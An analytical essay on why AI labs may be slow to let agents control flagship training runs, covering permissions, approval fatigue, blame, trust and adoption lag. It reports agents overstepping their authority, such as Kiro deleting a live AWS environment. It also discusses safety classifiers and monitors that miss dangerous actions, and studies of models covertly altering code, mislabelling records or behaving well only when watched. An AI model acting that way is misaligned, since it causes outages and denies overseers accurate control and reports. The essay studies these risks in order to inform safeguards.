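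The argument for limiting what an agent may touch is largely right for routine faults with known remedies. An agent that can only remove a few machines and restart from protected checkpoints can't do much harm, and SchedMate's predefined actions show that even a mediocre model can be useful there. But fixed rules already handle most routine faults, so these limits reduce a lab's reluctance most in the cases where it has the least to gain from using an agent.

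Narrow permissions make unfamiliar faults harder to fix. An agent allowed only to restart the run could not have fixed the bug in GPT-4.5's training, because the fix required a code change. Another fault might require new code, a different data mixture and a lower learning rate all at once, and an agent with permission to change all three would have nearly the broad access the lab was trying to avoid.

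A lab can avoid much of this problem by letting the agent make any change to a separate copy of the job, then having an engineer approve the complete repair. Most of the time spent on an unfamiliar fault goes into finding the cause. Claude saved roughly two days when it found why jobs were crashing on Anthropic's cluster. Saving 46 hours on a stopped flagship run would be worth about $11.5 million, and waiting half an hour for approval would lose only about 1% of that. Since the agent is nearly as valuable when it needs approval, the lab has little reason to let it act alone.

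A fault that appears only at full scale is the exception, because the agent has to experiment on the flagship run itself. If it needed 20 tests and waited half an hour for permission each time, the waiting would cost $2.5 million. The engineer could instead approve a plan for all 20 tests, with permissions that cover only the settings in the plan and expire when the tests end.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also do damage together. The PocketOS agent needed only to read files and send web requests, which coding agents ordinarily do. On a training run, a rollback is normally reversible because the later checkpoints still exist, but the restarted job can overwrite those checkpoints if it saves new ones under the same step numbers. An engineer who reviewed the permissions to roll back and to save checkpoints separately might approve both.

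Reviewing every combination of an agent's permissions soon becomes impractical as permissions are added. Five permissions form 10 pairs, while 20 form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, not counting the different orders in which the agent could use them. Narrow scope helps by keeping the number of permissions small.

A better defence is to protect the outcome directly, as AWS did with its minimum-capacity check after the 2017 outage. A lab could require that several usable checkpoints always exist outside the agent's reach. It could also count restarts for the whole run instead of for each agent, because ten agents with four restarts each could waste $10 million in a night. These checks work only for outcomes that engineers have anticipated and software can measure, so they cannot detect every change that quietly makes a model worse.

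That leaves human approval, which is much weaker than it looks if people have to give it often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and secretly replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

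The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have caught less than one percentage point more. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product, and the testers had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a flagship run. The classifier did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. In the cases it missed, it often identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

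If the classifier caught 89% of damaging actions on a training run, the number of clean trials needed for a three-day silent fault would fall from 430 to about 46. The actual catch rate would probably be lower, because a slightly high learning rate doesn't look dangerous the way a command to delete two thousand processes does.

People also remove safeguards that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off its agent's permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A lab's engineers could do the same unless the lab prevents it.

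The best remedy is to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands, which suggests that people examine plans more carefully. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier approve Claude's actions when he is doing his own coding, but reviews them himself when the work affects other teams. On a flagship run, requests to approve rollbacks would be rare enough to get proper attention, since K2 needed only 40 rollbacks in all of its pretraining. A lab could check that its engineers are still reading the requests by occasionally inserting one that looks dangerous but has no effect, as Anthropic did, and counting how many engineers refuse it.

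## Who answers when an agent causes an outage

An engineer who lets an agent act on a flagship run may have to explain what happened if the run fails. That could make the engineer reluctant to delegate even when the agent is reliable and its permissions are narrow.

Causing a failure, being blamed for it and being accountable for it are different things. Suppose an agent rolls a run back to the wrong checkpoint at 3 a.m. and wastes a day of training. The agent and whoever let it roll back that far both caused the loss, since it wouldn't have happened without both. Blame is a judgement that somebody acted badly, and it might fall on the on-call engineer, who was asleep. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain a failure and bear its consequences. A research director could have that duty without making a mistake.

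Business leaders don't agree on who should answer for an agent's mistakes. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a survey of more than 1,000 of them by researchers at the Wharton School. About a quarter chose the employee using the AI, and similar shares chose that employee's manager and the company's risk team. Only about 10% chose the vendor. The respondents were business leaders in general, not staff at AI labs, but an engineer at a lab probably can't rely on custom to settle the question either.

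### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. He held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, but a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will fail.

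One objection is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting exactly what damage will occur. If a lab gives an agent credentials to delete checkpoints, the lab can foresee that the agent might delete the wrong ones, even if nobody can say when or why. The lab also fully controls whether to grant those credentials. This objection applies to most of the expensive mistakes on a training run. It is weaker when nobody anticipated the kind of damage, as when two permissions that seemed harmless separately cause damage together.

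In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that the human nearest to an automated system can wrongly take the blame for its failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, with confusing instruments and little practice at that altitude, and much of the blame fell on them.

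An engineer could end up in a similar position if an agent made several changes to a run, failed to fix it and then woke the engineer to take over. But the person nearest to a failure sometimes did have control, and calling them a crumple zone could excuse carelessness. An engineer who had an hour and a full log before approving a rollback deserves more blame than one who had ten seconds and a one-line summary. Investigators need to know what the person could see and do at the time to tell these cases apart, and companies rarely publish that.

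### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a live system in mid-December, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and said the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention.

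The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that it failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon confirmed that the interruption affected this one service in one of its 39 regions and said no customer had contacted it about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources.

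Amazon disputes the cause and blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). According to The Decoder, it told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon also called the involvement of AI a coincidence. In its public reply, it doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but it does deny that a second incident affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

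The two accounts are largely compatible. If the role was too broad and Kiro used it to delete the environment, both contributed to the outage. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same by hand, but that doesn't show an engineer would have. Agents may be more likely than people to make the mistake of deleting a live environment to fix a problem. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public replies include no figures.

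"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have configured the role. If a colleague had set it up and the engineer didn't know how much it allowed, blaming the engineer would fit Elish's description well. If the engineer knew and turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation anyway, the blame would be fair.

AWS mainly blamed its own tool for the 2017 outage and added a safeguard. It also added safeguards after the Kiro outage, including mandatory peer review for production access, but publicly blamed the user and the permissions rather than the tool. Unlike the 2017 tool, Kiro was a product, so Amazon had a commercial reason to avoid blaming it.

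### Amazon's approval rules in March 2026

In early March, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to a Financial Times report cited in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

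On March 11, three weeks after its reply about Kiro, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

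Amazon did tighten its reviews, though. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change and get two people to review it before deployment. Executives also had to audit their teams' changes to live systems, according to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial that junior engineers need senior approval for every AI-assisted change.

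Both can be true, because the reported reset applies to changes to critical systems whether or not anyone used AI to make them. The evidence for a rule specific to AI is much weaker, since it comes from one newspaper's account of internal messages and Amazon denies it.

The reported losses also favour a rule that covers all changes, whether or not AI was involved. According to the internal documents, Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on March 2, to which its AI assistant Q contributed. It lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many, in another outage on March 5, after someone deployed a change without the formal approval process. None of the reports links that change to AI. Amazon added what Treadwell called "controlled friction" where a mistake could do the most damage, and a lab could do the same for its flagship run.

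Amazon attributed both failures to user error, although the agent reportedly acted alone in December and the AI tool only gave advice in March. It also admitted that its systems had let the March error spread further than it should have. An engineer reading the two statements could still reasonably conclude that they would be blamed for an outage even if they had given an agent control.

### Why an engineer might refuse a good delegation

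Suppose an agent saves the illustrative run half an hour per incident, worth $125,000, but in one incident in 1,000 it causes a silent fault that costs $18 million. The engineer who delegates to the agent gets a little credit for each saving, worth perhaps $50 in future pay. If the agent causes the fault, the engineer takes the blame and loses a promotion and a bonus worth $200,000. The engineer's figures are invented, but they show how delegating can benefit the lab on average while leaving the engineer worse off.

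| | Lab | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per incident | $125,000 | $50 |
| Loss from a silent fault | $18 million | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per incident | $18,000 | $200 |
| Expected value of delegating | +$107,000 | −$150 |

The engineer bears about 1% of the loss from a fault but receives only 0.04% of the gain. The lab breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 144, and the engineer at 1 in 4,000. Between those rates, the engineer turns down delegations that would benefit the lab. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets the engineer's threshold would take about 12,000 trials without a failure, compared with 430 for the lab's.

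The problem of accountability could persist even if everyone knew the agent's exact failure rate, unlike the problems of reliability and permissions. But no lab is known to have reported it, and the argument depends on assumptions about credit, blame and who makes the decision.

### How well the argument's premises hold

Engineers may gain more from delegation than the example accounts for. If an agent answers the alarm at 3 a.m., the on-call engineer can sleep. In the example, an engineer who valued the sleep at more than $150 would delegate. An engineer may also have to answer for delay, since a seven-hour wait costs the lab $1.75 million.

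The Kiro outage is evidence against the premise that fear of blame makes engineers refuse to give agents control. If the Financial Times's sources are right, AWS engineers let an agent act alone on a live service, and the senior employee called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". But much less was at stake with Cost Explorer in one region than with a flagship run, and the engineers may have been bolder for that reason.

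Companies can also reduce the blame. In a blameless incident review, colleagues assume that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for changes to the system that would prevent a repeat. AWS's public account of the 2017 outage followed this approach and named no engineer. Amazon says it also reviewed the Kiro outage under its long-standing Correction of Error process, in which staff study incidents whether or not customers noticed them. In the payoff example, delegation becomes worthwhile for the engineer if the engineer is personally blamed for fewer than a quarter of serious faults.

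However, engineers have to believe that the review will protect them. Managers decide promotions separately and will remember whose agent ruined the run. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, describes similar distrust over AI use at Amazon. The company told employees that how much they used AI tools would not count in their performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers were watching anyway.

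A review also needs an honest record. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for Amazon's March meeting, and that someone had removed a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the later one. If the record omits an agent's role in a failure, engineers may avoid blame, but they can't learn how to use the agent more safely.

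Leaders may reward engineers for using agents, which increases the engineer's benefit from using them. In the example, an extra reward of $150 per incident would let the engineer break even. Meta's technology chief has publicly praised an engineer for spending the equivalent of his salary on AI use. A Meta employee also built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by how much text AI models processed for them.

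Such rewards may not encourage delegation where it would be most valuable. Amazon employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb an internal ranking called Kirorank, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. An engineer at a lab could likewise collect the reward by giving agents hundreds of harmless tasks while keeping them away from the flagship run. A reward based on hours of training saved, minus the cost of any damage, would be harder to game, though a silent fault might not surface until after the lab had paid.

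### Whether a named owner is accountable in more than name

A lab can reduce an engineer's fear of blame by deciding in advance who answers for the agent's actions. For example, a research director could answer for anything the agent does within its fixed limits, while the on-call engineer answers only for departures from the procedure.

The director would face the same risk but see more of the benefit. At about one unusual fault every three nights, the agent would handle roughly 120 a year, saving about $15 million against expected damage of $2.2 million. The director could take credit for the whole saving, while an engineer on the night shift might see only a few incidents. The chance of at least one silent fault that year would still be 11%, so the lab would have to agree beforehand that one such fault doesn't prove the decision was wrong.

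No director could follow everything the agents do. At OpenAI, agents work 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or nearly 25 hours for every eight a person works. Even if an owner had time to read the agents' reports, the reports might be wrong, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The owner would see even less under a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company based on it. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes Tane's idea that agents should answer every alarm and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. This would save engineers much routine work, but the person would see only the hardest cases, often after the agent had already tried something, and would rely on the evidence the agent chose. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, considers AI agents the most complex software people have ever built,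 which makes it harder to check an agent's account of an outage in a hurry.

An owner can still be accountable for the agent's limits without following each action. If the agent needlessly rolls back 4,000 steps, the director may have no idea why it chose that checkpoint, but can explain why the limit was 5,000 and decide whether to lower it. To be accountable in more than name, the owner needs logs that the agent can't edit and the authority to narrow or withdraw the agent's permissions. If executives had insisted on broad permissions over the director's objections, the director would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision the executives made.

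### When the lab makes the agent it uses

After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder could blame outside firms such as Cursor and Railway. A frontier lab that runs its own agent on its own cluster has no outside maker to hold liable, so it pays for whatever the agent destroys.

A lab that uses its own agent has no outside vendor to compensate it for an outage, but it may not lose much by this. Software contracts often cap a vendor's liability at a small multiple of what the customer paid, so a lab that bought an agent for $10 million would have little hope of recovering $240 million. Unlike most customers, a lab with an in-house agent can also examine the model and replay the incident, which makes the failure easier to explain, and it can retrain the agent.

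When a lab uses its own agent, disputes that would otherwise be between customer and vendor are between teams. After a bad rollback, the team responsible for the run could blame the people who trained the agent. Those people could in turn blame the infrastructure team for granting the agent too much permission, much as Amazon publicly blamed permissions in the Kiro case. A lab that also sells its agent has a commercial reason to accept that explanation, whether or not it is the best one.

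One remedy is to add the chip-hours the agent saves to its developers' compute budget and subtract those it wastes. This works for small mistakes, but a three-day silent fault would waste 7.2 million chip-hours, which may be more than the team has. If the team wouldn't bear the whole loss, it has an incentive to ask for broader permissions than the lab should grant, which is the opposite of the engineer's problem.

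Only the lab's leadership both gains from every saving and bears every loss. Because a flagship run is so important, senior leaders will probably decide what an agent may do on it, so one engineer's fear of blame should matter less there than on ordinary systems. Leaders also have careers to protect, but they can fall behind a competitor if they refuse to give agents control too often.

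## When managers trust an agent with a costly system

The leaders who decide what an agent may do on a flagship run can't personally check every log and repair, so they have to trust the agent to some degree. People often trust a machine more or less than its performance justifies.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person leaves to the system. An exhausted engineer might leave the night's alarms to an agent she doesn't trust, while a company rule requiring approval might stop a manager who trusts the same agent from relying on it. Trust influences reliance most when a system is too complex to understand completely, which is true of any agent built on a language model.

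Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it "disuse" when people reject a capable system and "misuse" when they rely on a system inappropriately. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) gives an example of disuse in which drivers who distrust an automated car may keep control even though the automation would drive more safely and efficiently.

On the illustrative run of 100,000 chips, an agent that saves half an hour per incident is worth having if it causes a three-day silent fault in fewer than 1 in 144 incidents. The table shows what happens when a manager misjudges that rate.

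| Manager's estimate | True rate | Manager's decision | Average result per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | Withhold control | Misses a gain of $107,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | Give control | Loses $235,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | Give control | Gains about $121,000 |

The manager in the last row overestimates the danger tenfold but still makes the right decision. Poor calibration costs money only when the manager's estimate falls on the wrong side of the break-even rate.

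A manager can also trust an agent's skill without trusting its aims. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They separate trust from trustworthiness, which depends on ability (skill at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to acceptable principles). For an agent, ability means picking the right checkpoint, while benevolence and integrity depend on whether training gave it the aims the lab intended.

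### Experiments on algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on distrust of machines concern the machines' ability. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw the model's forecasts and the true results beside their own. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or nothing. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

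People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though the human forecasters did worse. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human, but this group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing the model make mistakes reliably lowered participants' confidence in it, while seeing people make larger mistakes had no consistent effect on confidence in people.

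In one airline study, people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen its forecasts. This was not simply because they misjudged which forecaster was better, since they expected the model to rank about 16 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves only 9. Their estimates were also more realistic than those of people with no experience of the task, who expected the model to get about 30 right. It got 6.

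The effect could be modest, though. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% still bet on it after seeing it make mistakes, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

A little control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) asked 288 participants to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test and told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

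The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it, 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2 percentiles. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model.

An engineer might likewise accept an agent's rollbacks more readily if she could move the restart point by a few hundred steps. This would be an easy way to overcome unjustified distrust. But it could also make her comfortable with a dangerous agent, because moving the restart point slightly won't fix a bug the agent missed in the code.

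### From forecasts to training runs

Rejecting the model was a mistake in these studies because it made better forecasts on average and no single forecast could cost a participant more than a dollar or so. But a manager who withdraws control from an agent after one serious error may be acting sensibly. Suppose an agent has handled 150 incidents without damage. Its expected failure rate by Laplace's rule of succession is 1 in 152, just low enough to break even on the three-day silent fault. If it causes such a fault in the next incident, the expected rate rises to about 1 in 77, and the lab should take control back until it knows more.

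The participants also couldn't investigate why a forecast was wrong, whereas engineers can trace a fault, narrow the agent's permissions and try again. Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, so they might have been more forgiving of an agent that its developers regularly retrain.

The participants were mostly students and online workers, but professional experience doesn't necessarily remove the aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with more expertise relied less on an algorithm and did worse as a result. Their later paper cites a survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

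Who makes the decision may also matter. People were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although this compares separate experiments. A research director choosing between an agent and an on-call engineer might therefore be more open to the agent than the engineer would be.

People who use coding agents often make the opposite mistake of relying on them too much. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's permission study approved a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic also reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

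Anthropic's own staff don't seem especially averse to agents either. The classifier-based auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. Anthropic presents the agent's attempt to end training jobs on hundreds of chips as evidence that the classifier works. A company with a strong aversion to agents would probably have responded by requiring people to approve more of the agents' actions. This is evidence that a lab can see an agent make an alarming mistake and continue to give it a lot of freedom, though it doesn't show what agents are allowed to do on Anthropic's flagship runs.

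### How users change with experience

Seeing an agent make mistakes doesn't always reduce trust in it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom the longer they used it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

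Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits the finding that people accept imperfect algorithms they can adjust, since a user who can interrupt an agent doesn't have to accept everything it does.

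Some of the increase may have other causes. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so users may just be learning to change a setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

The longest periods of uninterrupted work also grew. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

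Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One of its reasons is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust played a part. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

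Anthropic also compares the longest turns with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. The comparison is weak support, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because an agent may work much faster than a person, so a 45-minute turn could cover several hours of human work. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also claim that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies sell AI products, so they benefit if customers delegate more.

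Even if the overhang is real for ordinary coding, it may not exist for flagship runs. Users choose which tasks to give Claude and can keep for themselves those they think it would do badly. Experienced users may manually approve fewer actions because they have become better at choosing suitable tasks. An on-call engineer for a flagship run can't choose which faults occur.

Mistakes in coding sessions also usually do little damage. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions on Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (Anthropic's example is emailing a customer). A programmer can usually discard bad code before anyone uses it, so letting an agent work for 45 minutes risks little more than 45 minutes. Losing 45 minutes of the illustrative flagship run would cost nearly $190,000, and a silent fault would cost far more.

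The experienced users' way of supervising agents also works badly at night. They can approve fewer actions because they are there to interrupt, but a lab gains most from an agent's control when no engineer is watching. The lab would need monitoring software that stops the agent, or an agent that reliably recognises when it needs help. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

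People also supervise less when the work is harder to follow. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people rely on the agent more without trusting it more, and a lab's engineers may give the least supervision to the complicated repairs where the lab most wants a person involved.

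### Distrust of an agent's aims

A highly skilled agent could still be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. This matters more on a flagship run than on most other systems because the run produces the lab's next leading model. An agent that could change the training data, the code or the programs that score the model's behaviour might alter its successor's aims as well as waste compute. The successor could then help train the model after it.

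The loss formula includes only chip-hours and delay, so it can't measure the harm from a change in the model's aims. A model with altered aims could still have a normal training loss curve, so protections that limit the damage from ordinary mistakes may do little against this harm.

Some experimental evidence suggests the worry is reasonable. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2026 that, in simulations of high-stakes work, leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled records in ways that would affect later outcomes. The researchers built the scenarios to look for such failures, so the results show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in a lab.

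Anthropic has published several assessments of the wider risk that misaligned models contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put it at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models deployed by that summer. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, makes three main claims:

- Experience with earlier models and the way the model was trained give little reason to expect dangerous aims.
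- Tests found no consistent dangerous aims, although they did find limited misalignment in particular contexts.
- The model was unable to undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

The last claim gets weaker as agents improve. An agent that a lab would consider putting in control of a flagship run is presumably reliable at complex tasks, so the lab can't use limited reliability as evidence that the tests are sound.

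METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the February report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how well the tests could detect misalignment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed. Similar behaviour might therefore remain undetected.

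A later Anthropic report called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating.

These ratings are still low, and they don't measure the chance that an agent would tamper with a training run. But they have risen as models have become more capable, so a lab might have more reason to worry about a better model's aims, even though it should have less reason to doubt the model's competence.

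### Whether a good record would be enough

A long record of good work can show that an agent is competent, if the lab has enough suitable trials. The record is weaker evidence about the agent's aims, because a misaligned agent might behave well whenever the lab could catch it misbehaving.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent has aims that would lead it to tamper with a successor. If such an agent would reveal itself in one of every 100 incidents, then 430 incidents without any sign of tampering would reduce that probability to about 1 in 7,500. But if it would tamper only where nobody could notice, the clean record would be equally likely whether or not the agent had those aims, so the probability would stay at 1% no matter how many incidents there were.

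Real cases probably fall between these extremes. The misalignment that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6 depended on context, and a model that misbehaves only in some contexts should eventually do so visibly if people use it enough. METR said that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident in its conclusion about the model.

The value of the record also depends on how well the lab monitors its agents. METR reports that tests in 2026 found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems. Until a lab fixes such weaknesses, a clean record partly reflects gaps in its monitoring.

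Labs can't verify their engineers' motives from a work record either, and a dishonest engineer could also tamper with a run. But an engineer has colleagues with different motives, and a career and legal obligations to consider. Copies of one model share its aims, so a different model or a person should review an agent's work. A lab could also test agents in settings that the agents can't easily distinguish from real work.

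A lab that distrusts an agent's aims has much more reason to withhold some permissions than others. Restarting a failed job from its latest checkpoint gives the agent little chance to influence the next model's values. Changing the data, the training code or the scoring programs gives it far more, so the lab could reasonably keep requiring approval for those changes long after it lets the agent handle restarts alone.

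Keeping an agent off the flagship cluster won't protect the next model's aims if engineers merge the agent's code into the training program without reading it carefully.

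## Whether adoption would lag well behind capability

Adoption lag is the time between an agent's demonstrated ability to do a task and the point at which the lab routinely allows it to do so. Costly mistakes, awkward permissions, fear of blame and doubts about an agent's aims could all lengthen the lag. Together they support an argument with four premises:

1. Agents show that they can do the work before anyone can prove that they rarely do damage.
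2. Narrow permissions can't cheaply remove the worst losses.
3. Accountability and trust change more slowly than models do.
4. Competition doesn't override these obstacles.

If all four premises are true, labs will give agents control of flagship runs well after agents are good enough to have it. The first two matter most, because a lab that could prove an agent safe as soon as it proved competent, or could limit the damage from its mistakes, would have little reason to wait. Under these premises, the delay could be two months or ten years, and it could differ between restarting a run and changing its code.

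### Ability comes before proof

After 20 or 30 incidents, an agent might convince everyone that it picks good checkpoints. Proving that it rarely does damage takes longer, and how much longer depends on how often it has a failure to handle. On the illustrative run of 100,000 chips, fixed rules might handle all but about one failure a day, leaving the rest to the agent. The lab can start counting these incidents while the agent only proposes actions.

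| What the lab wants to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary rollbacks of 5,000 steps | 63 | 2 months |
| Silent faults that last three days | 430 | 14 months |
| Loss of forty days of work | 5,800 | 16 years |

In each row, the lab wants to show that the mistake is rare enough that an agent saving half an hour per incident would break even. A flagship run may last only a few months, so the lab would have to include incidents from its other large runs.

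The lab also replaces its models every few months. An agent could therefore earn permission to roll back runs while it is still the lab's best model, but it would probably be replaced before it had a long enough track record on silent faults. The first premise is true in both cases, but it implies a short wait for rollbacks and a long wait for changes that can do hidden damage.

The second premise is false for restarts and rollbacks, because protected checkpoints are cheap and largely rule out the case in the table's sixteen-year row. It is true for code and data, because the loss depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed, which no permission setting controls.

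A lab can get most of an agent's help with code while an engineer still approves each repair. That may lengthen the lag, because the lab has less to gain from removing the supervision.

### The case for a long lag

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known general case for slow adoption. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and people's adoption of those applications. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so methods can improve quickly while hospitals and courts hardly change.

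Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most use simple, decades-old statistical models. They think safety is a major reason, because the harder a model is to understand, the harder it is to anticipate in testing what could go wrong in use.

One of their examples is a tool from the medical-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the test data partly revealed which patients had it.

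A lab could make the same mistake with an agent by testing it on records of old incidents that include notes engineers wrote after they had found the cause. The agent would look excellent at diagnosis until it faced a new fault, which would have no such notes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "capability-reliability gap" in work where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improved in a similar loop, with better software allowing more driving, which produced better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how much driving developers could add in each round.

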